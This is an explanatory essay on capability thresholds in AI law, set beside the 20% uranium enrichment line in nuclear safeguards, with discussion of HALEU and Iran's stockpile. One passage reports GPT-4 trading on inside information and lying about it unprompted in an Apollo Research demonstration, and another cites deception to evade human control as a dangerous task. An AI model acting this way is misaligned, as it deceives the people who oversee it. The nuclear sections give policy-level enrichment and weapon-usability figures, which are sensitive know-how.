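# Capability Thresholds in AI Regulation: When a Model's Level of Ability Becomes a Legal Category

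## What the law can classify an AI model by

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model enters a legal class or its maker takes on a duty. Lawmakers turned to such thresholds because of general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train these models on broad collections of text, code and images, and a single model can draft a contract, tutor a child or look for errors in a program. A law that classifies products by their purpose is hard to apply to a model with so many uses. Since 2023, several governments have tried to classify models by how powerful they are, either by testing what a model can do or by measuring something that tends to increase with ability.

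"Frontier model" usually means a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability of its time, but *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition. Some authors compare a model with the best existing ones, some also require that it threaten public safety, and some use the amount of computation that went into training, so a model can qualify under one definition but not another.

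A law that regulates a class of AI models needs a test for which models belong to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity receives more scrutiny. Such rules predate AI regulation. For example, American banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as systemically important and receive closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. The choice of quantity matters more than the value, because a law that uses the wrong quantity will miss its target at any value. Most public argument about AI thresholds, however, concerns the value.

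### One model under each basis

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that turns out to be exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities in source code, which are flaws that let an attacker break into a computer or crash it. A bank's security team and a criminal both use the model to find the same flaws, the team to patch them and the criminal to break in.

A law could classify a model by the content of its output. California requires certain providers of generative AI to include digital watermarks from 2026. A watermark on a list of software flaws would show that a machine wrote the list, but not whether the list is dangerous. A stricter rule might forbid output that contains working attack code, but a bank may want the same code an attacker would use, to prove that a flaw is real.

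A system's intended purpose is the use for which its provider supplies it. The EU's AI Act bases its high-risk class on intended purpose, covering areas such as hiring and education. A program that ranks job applicants falls inside that class even if it is mediocre, while a model that its maker sells as a general coding assistant falls outside it, no matter how many software flaws the model can find.

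A law can classify a model by how people use it, which separates a bank that uses a model to find flaws in its own software from a criminal who uses one to break into computers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells the Attorney General in section 4 to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to access or damage computers without authorization. This covers the criminal, even one with a poor model, and leaves the bank alone, but it comes only after the break-in. Other laws count users. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. A model that finds software flaws but has only fifty customers would fall far below such a threshold.

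Lawmakers could instead classify by developer, using headcount or revenue. Bommasani and colleagues caution against this. When they wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could all look small by such measures, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small entity can build an influential model. A headcount rule would also cover huge firms from other industries that were only trying AI out. Under such a rule, whether our flaw-finder was regulated would depend on how many people its developer employed.

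The law can also classify a model by the amount of computation used to train it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold includes every model with a training run that large, whether or not the model can find software flaws. A small model trained only on code and past vulnerabilities would fall below the threshold even if it could find such flaws.

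A capability test classifies a model by what it can do. Bommasani and colleagues give almost the same example, a threshold on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures how well models identify software vulnerabilities. They compare it with the American limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories check at 100 parts per million. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 also relies on capability, directing the head of the National Security Agency to determine the level of cyber capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order's next section instead sets a priority for prosecution based on use. A capability test covers the flaw-finder before anyone has used it and whatever its maker calls it, but it also covers the bank's copy.

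The choice of test matters because some systems may be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general tests, as a model specialised in finding software flaws would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges this problem but still uses general benchmarks to define frontier AI, as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

The most direct basis is estimated risk, meaning how likely serious harm is and how bad it would be, given who has the model and how well its potential victims can defend themselves. The estimate for the flaw-finder may be low if only the software's maintainers have it, but it rises if anyone can download the same model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that a risk-based definition could leave out highly capable models that demonstrably pose little danger. But risk is even harder to measure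 than capability. The same paper describes a less familiar basis, novelty, modeled on the American statute that treats any chemical missing from an official inventory as new. Under a novelty rule, the flaw-finder would stay in the class while regulators were still learning what it could do, and drop out once they knew. If what they learned was alarming, another rule would have to cover it.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

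Technical writing distinguishes performance from capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses "performance" for technical measures such as loss (the amount of error in a model's predictions) and "capability" for the ability to complete concrete tasks and solve problems in the world. Legal definitions can cover more than what a model does on the first request. Executive Order 14110, for example, covered models that exhibit, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at dangerous tasks.

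Propensity is what a model tends to do. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the evaluation group Apollo Research showed GPT-4 engaging in insider trading and then lying about it, with no instruction to do either. Placing a trade and writing a false explanation are ordinary skills, so the finding concerned the model's propensity. A capability threshold ignores propensity. It covers a model that can find flaws in a system even if the model never probes one unless a user asks, and it excludes a model with bad tendencies but little skill.

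Safeguards, such as a filter that intercepts requests for attack code, limit what users can obtain from a model without changing what the model can do. Under Executive Order 14110, a model met the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" even if its developer supplied it with safeguards against the dangerous uses. The likely reason is that a thief could copy the model without its safeguards.

Companies draw the same distinction in their own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition of a capability threshold as a "prespecified level of AI capability" that signals higher risk under the existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them. Capability determines how strong the safeguards have to be, and risk is what remains once they are in place. A law that counted safeguards when deciding which models belong to the class would be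 using a risk threshold, even if its drafters called it a capability threshold.

### From compute to capability to risk

Most of the AI thresholds that governments had adopted or proposed by early 2025 were compute thresholds, which measure none of this directly. They are set at a number of operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The threshold applies to the total over the whole training run, not the number per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 10,000 such chips a year. They estimate that the computing would cost about $70 million, and a tenth of that for 10²⁵, the figure at which the EU presumes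 that a model poses systemic risk.

Legislators had practical reasons for choosing compute. It correlates with ability, it is easy to calculate, and a developer who cuts it to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a worse model. Because training costs rise with compute, a compute threshold also exempts most universities and small firms. The strongest reason is that a company can estimate compute before training starts, while testers can measure capability only once the model exists, and nobody can observe its effects on society until people are using it. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a duty about handling training data is hard to impose on a company that learns only after deployment that the duty applied.

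Another advantage, according to Heim and Koessler, is that outsiders such as data centre operators could verify the figure. This is still mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that all three relied on developers' self-reported figures.

Lawmakers care about harm, and training compute is only indirectly related to it. Heim and Koessler explain that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that none of these correlations is perfect.

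"Scaling laws" describe a fairly smooth relationship between compute and loss, but they hold for a given training method, and methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match an old 10²⁶ model with a sixteenth of the operations, about 6 × 10²⁴, which would be below both the EU and American thresholds.

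The relationship between loss and capability is less regular. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when scores jumped. Critics attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. Even if they are right, the jumps may still matter to a regulator, because an attack on a bank's server also either succeeds or fails. After the main training run, fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools can improve performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes more than a twentyfold increase would, though fine-tuning typically adds only about 1% to the compute count. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the American threshold, could therefore perform like one above it.

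Users can also increase a model's ability after release by letting it work longer on a problem, or by running it many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold regimes and found that none imposes obligations based on the computation used at this stage. Some dangerous abilities also need little compute. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this problem by setting a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

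Estimating a model's risk from its capabilities requires information about the world outside the model. Heim and Koessler name the number and skill of people who want to do harm, society's capacity to absorb an attack, and whether the technology helps defenders more than attackers. A model that finds software flaws is far more dangerous where software goes unpatched for a year than where maintainers fix it overnight. More capability can even reduce some risks, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes.

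*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls compute a proxy for a proxy and warns that nested proxies tend to drift from their purpose. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers support compute thresholds if regulators use them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would accept them only alongside measures closer to the harm. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that security policy adopted compute because it was measurable, while neglecting effects observed in real operations.

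Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter, to find the models that deserve a closer look, and letting capability tests determine which protective measures a developer must take. Bommasani and colleagues also would not use compute alone, and the evidence supports at least that much. A good capability test removes the errors that come from using compute to estimate capability, but every capability threshold still leaves a gap between what a model can do and what harm will follow.

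### Rules, standards and bright lines

Legal theorists have long studied why legislators adopt thresholds that they know will misclassify some cases, under the heading of rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines a rule as a law whose content legislators set before people act, and a standard as one whose content a judge or regulator sets afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and an instruction to "ensure safe driving" is a standard. Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply, because each driver has to guess what an official will later consider safe.

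Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why rules sometimes fail to serve their purpose. Each rule has a justification and generalises about which cases serve it. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is a proxy for responsible driving. It is over-inclusive because it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless adults drive. For Schauer, it is a rule because officials treat it as a reason to act even in cases where it fits its purpose badly. If they judged each driver's responsibility instead, the age limit would be only a rule of thumb.

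Executive Order 14110 contained both a standard and a rule. Its broad definition, high performance at tasks that pose "a serious risk to security", was a standard, and two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a given model met it. Its provisional definition, more than 10²⁶ operations, was a rule that any engineer could apply. Capability thresholds can also take either form. The test in Anthropic's policy of whether a model can "significantly help" a person with basic training make a weapon is a standard, while a score on a named benchmark is a rule. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is harder to categorize because the benchmarking process is classified. Developers cannot determine for themselves whether a model meets it and have to ask the government, so it lacks much of what Kaplow values in rules, that people can easily tell how the law applies to what they plan to do.

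A company about to spend $70 million on a training run benefits from knowing beforehand which duties will follow. Schauer puts more weight on limiting officials' power than on this predictability. A police officer enforcing a speed limit decides how fast a car was going, but not which speeds are unlawful. Similarly, a numerical threshold leaves a regulator less room to single out a disfavoured company or exempt a persuasive one. Bommasani and colleagues also cite an earlier AI law in New York to warn that widespread "null compliance" may follow when the regulated firm alone decides whether it is covered.

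One weakness in the case for a bright line is that few companies train frontier models, so regulators could judge them case by case. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that policymakers start mainly with high-level principles under close oversight, because specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The case also depends heavily on which duties the line triggers. Heim and Koessler would attach light, provisional duties to crude measures and keep burdensome ones for better measures. That seems right, because when a compute threshold catches a model by mistake, the developer has to do some paperwork if the duty is to notify but may lose a product if the duty is to withhold release.

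Bommasani and colleagues observe that most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds set discrete boundaries. Better measurement would not fix this mismatch. A model trained with 0.99 × 10²⁶ operations is practically the same as one trained with 1.01 × 10²⁶, but only the second triggers the duties under a 10²⁶ threshold. Moving the threshold would create the same problem for another pair of models. A capability threshold could likewise separate two models that score a point apart on a test of finding software flaws.

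### The instruments, 2023 to 2026

- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- June 2024: the European Union adopts the AI Act.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- By June 2026: California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and a bipartisan federal draft would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws, as the law firm Pillsbury reports.
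- June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, and the US government issues an export directive.
- October 2026: the framework under Executive Order 14409 remains unpublished, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*.

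## How nuclear law sorts uranium by enrichment

Since the 1950s, nuclear law has set a threshold at 20% enrichment for uranium, which fuels both power stations and bombs. Enrichment is the share of the uranium that is the isotope uranium-235.

Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons, and so different masses. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 and 99.3% uranium-238, according to the *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Neutrons of any speed can split uranium-235, and each split releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. Uranium-238 mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, so a chain reaction is easier to sustain when the uranium contains a smaller share of it.

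Most commercial reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues explain in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (2024) that such fuel cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction in any quantity. Above about 6%, an explosive chain reaction becomes possible, but a weapon would need an impractically large mass of uranium. The mass needed falls as enrichment rises, and weapon designers generally use material enriched to about 90%. The IAEA classifies uranium as low enriched (LEU) below 20% and highly enriched (HEU) from 20% upwards, although the metal's properties do not change abruptly at that point.

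### How much work each level takes

Uranium's isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass. In a modern plant, operators convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so the gas passes through many in series. The plant produces two streams, enriched product and depleted uranium, known as tails.

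Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). For F kilograms of feed, P of product and W of tails, with uranium-235 fractions xf, xp and xw, the formula is:

SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either one. The formula therefore compares how well sorted the uranium is before and after the process. Since the process conserves both total uranium and uranium-235, F = P + W and F = P·(xp − xw)/(xf − xw).

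A plant that makes one kilogram of 4% enriched uranium from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails at 0.3%, needs 0.037/0.00411, or about 9 kilograms of feed, and leaves 8 kilograms of tails. V is 2.92 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, so the separative work is 2.92 + 46.18 − 43.83, or about 5.3 SWU. With the same feed and tails concentrations, a kilogram at 20% takes 48 kilograms of feed and 38 SWU, and a kilogram at 90% takes 218 kilograms of feed and 193 SWU.

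A kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% contains far more uranium-235 than a kilogram at 4%, so these figures make the last stretch look harder than it is. The table compares the levels for equal amounts of uranium-235.

| Enrichment | Uranium that contains 1 kg of uranium-235 | SWU per kg of uranium | SWU per kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 141 kg | 0 | 0 | 0% |
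| 4% | 25 kg | 5.3 | 132 | 62% |
| 20% | 5 kg | 38 | 192 | 89% |
| 60% | 1.7 kg | 125 | 209 | 97% |
| 90% | 1.1 kg | 193 | 214 | 100% |

Enriching uranium to 4% takes about six tenths of the work needed to reach weapon grade, and enriching it to 20% takes about nine tenths. (This ignores some uranium-235 that later stages leave in their own tails.) The early stages take the most work because they remove the most material, as the first column of weights shows. A plant that makes reactor fuel has already removed 116 of the original 141 kilograms, nearly all of it uranium-238, and going from 20% to 90% means removing only about four more. A country with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium is therefore much closer to a weapon than the percentages suggest, provided it has the centrifuges to continue.

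### What follows from the level

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept "safeguards", meaning accounting and inspection by the IAEA. Their agreements follow a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. It covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities, starting when uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, so low-enriched uranium is under safeguards too. Enrichment affects how closely inspectors watch the material, because under paragraph 6 the agency is to concentrate on material from which weapons "could readily be made" and minimise its checks on the rest.

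The agency applies this with two sets of numbers. One is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms for low-enriched uranium. A significant quantity is therefore 125 kilograms of uranium enriched to exactly 20%, but about 375 kilograms of uranium enriched to just below 20%. The IAEA classes highly enriched uranium as "direct use" material, because a weapon-maker would not have to enrich it further, and low-enriched uranium as "indirect use".

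The other set consists of conversion times, which estimate how long a state would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for its oxide or other pure compounds, and 3 to 12 months for uranium below 20%. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic because they assume the state has already built and tested the necessary facilities and made every non-nuclear part. The agency uses conversion times to decide how quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion, so material with a short conversion time needs more frequent checks.

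*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) argues that a significant quantity is not the least material that can make a bomb, though people often describe it that way. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that adopting the lower figure would require the IAEA, which is chronically short of money, to inspect about twice as often. The IAEA's values have not changed since its first glossary in 1980, and Moore's account suggests that budgets and politics explain this at least as much as physics does.

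Other rules in the system don't change abruptly at 20%. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the agency calculates "effective kilograms" by multiplying the weight by the square of the enrichment. One effective kilogram is 625 kilograms of uranium at 4%, 25 at 20% or about 1.2 at 90%. A site that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram counts as a facility and has fuller reporting duties. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, defines the unit with the same squared weighting in the Code of Federal Regulations. INFCIRC/153 also lets a state exempt up to one kilogram from safeguards, measured with a different weighting formula. That formula changes at 20%, but both versions give the same result there, so a state gains no advantage by staying just below that level.

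American rules on physical protection address a different danger, theft. The strictest class, Category I, begins at a "formula quantity" of strategic material, which includes uranium only if it is enriched to 20% or more. The NRC's *Formula quantity* sets this threshold at 5,000 grams, counting the grams of uranium-235 plus 2.5 times the grams of uranium-233 and plutonium. Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% can be classed no higher than Category II, which begins at 10 kilograms of contained uranium-235, and uranium below 10% can be classed no higher than Category III. As a result, 25 kilograms of uranium at 20% falls into Category I, while a tonne at 19.75%, with nearly forty times as much uranium-235, stays in Category II. According to Kemp and colleagues, Category II protection aims to detect a theft early, while Category I protection has to prevent it.

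### Quantity, form and promised use

Besides enrichment, these rules take into account the quantity of uranium and its chemical and physical form. A laboratory with a few grams of 90% uranium cannot make a bomb, so INFCIRC/153 requires the agency, if the state asks, to exempt gram quantities used as sensors in instruments. Highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel has a conversion time of one to three months, rather than days, because a weapon-maker would first have to separate it from intensely radioactive waste. Enrichment plays no part in the rules for plutonium, the other main bomb material. Nearly all plutonium is direct-use material, with a significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

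The legal treatment of uranium also depends on what a state has promised to do with it. Safeguards verify that material in peaceful use stays there. Under paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, inspectors look for diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so they need only show that material is missing, not that a government is building a bomb. Paragraph 14 allows a state to withdraw uranium from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor. The state must tell the agency and promise not to use the material in weapons, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. A change in declared use can therefore take uranium out of inspection even if its enrichment stays the same.

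A state's intentions matter less than its promises. When the IAEA plans inspections, it maps the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain one significant quantity. It specifies that this analysis involves no judgement about whether the state intends to take any of them. Planners do consider six "state-specific factors", including the state's fuel-cycle technology and how well it has cooperated with inspectors, but these must be based on facts. Governments are supposed to face the same kind of analysis whether their relations are good or bad.

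### Where the 20% line came from

The 20% line dates from Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States exported research reactors in the 1950s. According to Kemp and colleagues, the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied in 1954 how useful uranium of various enrichments would be in a bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the responsible US agency, concluded from this work that uranium below 10% could not be used in a weapon in any quantity, while uranium between 10 and 20% had "weapon significance" in large enough quantities. The commission nevertheless allowed exports up to 20%, partly because reactors that used lower enrichments would cost more, but only in quantities too small for a weapon. The original rule therefore combined an enrichment limit with a quantity limit.

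After a new study in the mid-1960s, the commission dropped the quantity limit from its domestic security rules and exempted any amount of uranium below 20%. INFCIRC/153 used 20% in its exemption formula in 1972, and the NRC adopted 20% in 1979 as the lower limit for weapon-usable uranium in its physical protection rule. It is unclear why the American regulators set aside the Los Alamos finding, because the details remain classified. In 1984 J. Carson Mark, who had run the laboratory's theoretical division for decades, told Congress that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10%.

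Kemp and colleagues offer some likely reasons. Almost no one used uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% outside research reactors. Each reactor held too little for a bomb, and regulators thought simultaneous thefts from several reactors implausible. The commission also took advice from an industry panel that expected future reactors to run on plutonium. Plutonium is a much better bomb material, so the extra risk from uranium at 15% would have seemed trivial. But uranium turned out to be plentiful and cheap, and the expected shift to plutonium never happened. If this account is right, regulators chose a line that suited the reactors of their day, and later engineers mistook it for a physical boundary.

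### Reactor fuel just below the line

Companies now want to build power reactors that need fuel enriched to between 10 and 20%, called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Many designers favour 19.75%, because more uranium-235 makes almost every design problem easier. These reactors would need much more fuel than research reactors do. The US government is funding more than ten designs, including TerraPower's Natrium, with cores that would each hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU.

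Kemp and colleagues argue that one such core might contain enough material for a bomb without further enrichment. They used the Serber-Bethe-Feynman formula, which estimates explosive yield from the initial size of the bomb's uranium core, the size at which its expansion stops the chain reaction, and how fast the reaction grows. They conclude that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon, and that several hundred to 1,000 kilograms at 19.75% could match or exceed the 15 kilotons of the Hiroshima bomb. A tonne of the metal would form a ball 46 centimetres across, which might still fit in a delivery van with its surrounding parts. Stray neutrons from uranium-238 could set off the reaction too early and weaken the explosion, but Kemp and colleagues reply that this problem is far worse in reactor-grade plutonium, which bomb-makers have used successfully.

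They propose either keeping power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12% enrichment or giving weapon-sized quantities of HALEU the Category I protection that highly enriched uranium receives. One of the five, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, has since addressed the question of quantity in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025). A Category I quantity for HALEU would restore something like the double limit of the 1950s.

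The nuclear industry and some engineers objected. The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, raised concerns in an open letter to the editor of *Science*, which had published the article. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, find the case that this uranium could be used to make a weapon "unconvincing in several respects". They want regulators to set the limit by weighing risks against benefits, and they think a lower limit would do real damage to reactor technology. Kemp and colleagues had also presented a limit of 10 to 12% as a reasonable balance, at which many designs could go ahead with "only modest economic consequences". Both sides therefore accept a trade-off, but they disagree about how practical the bomb is and how much harm a lower limit would do.

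Another reply is that some of the fuel would be hard to steal in sufficient quantity. Some reactors would use uranium in tiny coated particles, packed into graphite pebbles. *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels* calculates that a thief would need about 150,000 pebbles, roughly two years' supply for such a reactor, to collect the tonne of uranium needed for one weapon. This is a good answer to the worry about theft, but a weaker one to the worry that a government could take pebbles from its own reactor, although it would still have to extract the uranium from them.

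In January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge of American nuclear weapons, answered the article in a letter that the agency also published (NNSA 2025). Hruby wrote that reactor type, enrichment, quantity and form all matter in judging the risk. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) reports in *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) that the agency was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies. Settling the technical question probably requires access to classified data, because the exact constants in the formula come from classified weapons tests and Kemp and colleagues had to approximate them from open sources.

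The IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium corresponds to about 380 kilograms at 19.75% enrichment, which is within the range that Kemp and colleagues consider enough for a bomb. They disagree with the agency mainly about conversion time. The IAEA allows 3 to 12 months because it assumes that the material needs more enrichment first, but Kemp and colleagues warn that a country with HALEU could be "only days away from a bomb". If they are right, inspectors are checking this material too rarely.

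### Iran's enrichment to 60%

The dispute with Iran concerns material on the other side of the line. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted restrictions on its nuclear activities in return for relief from sanctions (Reuters, *Factbox-Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump*, 2026). One restriction capped enrichment at 3.67%, which is enough for power-reactor fuel. By the formula above, reaching that level takes a little under six tenths of the separative work needed to reach 90%. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran then exceeded the cap in stages, and in 2021 it began enriching to 60%, which leaves only about 3% of the work.

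The 3.67% cap came from the 2015 deal with Iran. INFCIRC/153 sets no maximum, so a state that declares its material and admits inspectors can enrich to 60% without breaking its safeguards agreement. The UN Security Council has separately required Iran to halt certain nuclear activities. Those resolutions were suspended under the 2015 deal and came back into force in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

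The IAEA board's complaint against Iran this year has been the lack of access. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026, and on 9 September it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. Iran's ambassador told the board that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". The Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China can veto any measure.

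The agency last estimated the 60% stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025, when the bombing began. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that inspectors cannot establish its present size, composition or location. That amount would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and as a pure compound it would have a conversion time of one to three weeks. The agency also has not seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. It admits in a confidential report of 13 November 2026 that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Since the 2025 strikes Iran has given inspectors periodic access to undamaged sites,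 the Arms Control Association reports. In September 2026 they inspected one of these, the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The agency can therefore still check ordinary reactor fuel, but it cannot verify material for which its rules require much faster detection.

Negotiators have concentrated on the stockpile. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, and an interim deal in June left two months for nuclear talks, according to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026). AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, which means mixing it with less enriched uranium. Blending 440.9 kilograms at 60% with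 natural uranium would produce about 1.4 tonnes at 20% or 8 tonnes at 4%. The final percentage matters because a country that later wanted weapon-grade material would have to repeat about a tenth of the total enrichment work if it started from 20%, and more than a third if it started from 4%.

Shipping the uranium abroad would put it further out of Iran's reach, but RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has ruled that out. The two months passed without a nuclear agreement, and the talks were still in doubt in December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

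## Writing a capability level into law and keeping it current

Uranium enrichment is a physical quantity, so competent laboratories should get the same figure for the same sample. AI ability has no comparable unit, so lawmakers have to describe the level in words, compare one model with another, or use something measurable in place of ability. These methods differ in how early a developer can tell whether a planned model will fall under the law. The timing matters because some duties start before the model exists. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to write a safety protocol and build a means of shutting the model down before they began training, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

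### Ways to draft the line

The most direct method is to describe the dangerous tasks. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception.

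This wording still works when training methods change, because it concerns only what the model can do. But it does not define how much easier a task must become to count as "substantially" easier. The law firm Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), noted the ambiguity and advised companies to seek guidance. A developer may be unsure whether a model meets the definition even after testing the finished version, yet the order's reporting duties applied to companies merely "demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model. The size condition also left a gap, because developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. A copy with five billion parameters would have fallen outside the definition regardless of its capabilities.

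A law can instead compare each model with a reference model. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained above that figure in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* summarises the test as similar performance on "commonly used benchmarks". Specifying the year fixed the level at 2024 ability, so the bill would still have covered a model that reached the same performance in 2028 with a tenth of the compute.

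The reference model did not exist. The most capable models of the time used 5 × 10²⁵ operations or fewer, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. The first model above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025 (Center for Data Innovation, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). A developer would have had to estimate what a larger 2024 model would have scored, and then predict its own model's score before training it. This would have left a company close to the threshold unsure whether the clause applied, though a university with a small model could be confident that it did not.

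*Thoughts on SB 1047* notes that it is hard to aim a law only at models that could cause massive harm, and describes two mechanisms the early bill used for this purpose. One was the compute test. The other was a "limited duty exemption" for developers who could give reasonable assurance that their model lacked hazardous capabilities, or show that it was no more capable than a model already exempt.

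MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics still feared the equivalence clause would cover smaller and smaller models over time. In June 2024 the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the clause and added a minimum training cost, so the bill covered only models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. "We're not looking to cover startups," Wiener told a town hall, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Later committee amendments also removed the limited duty exemption.

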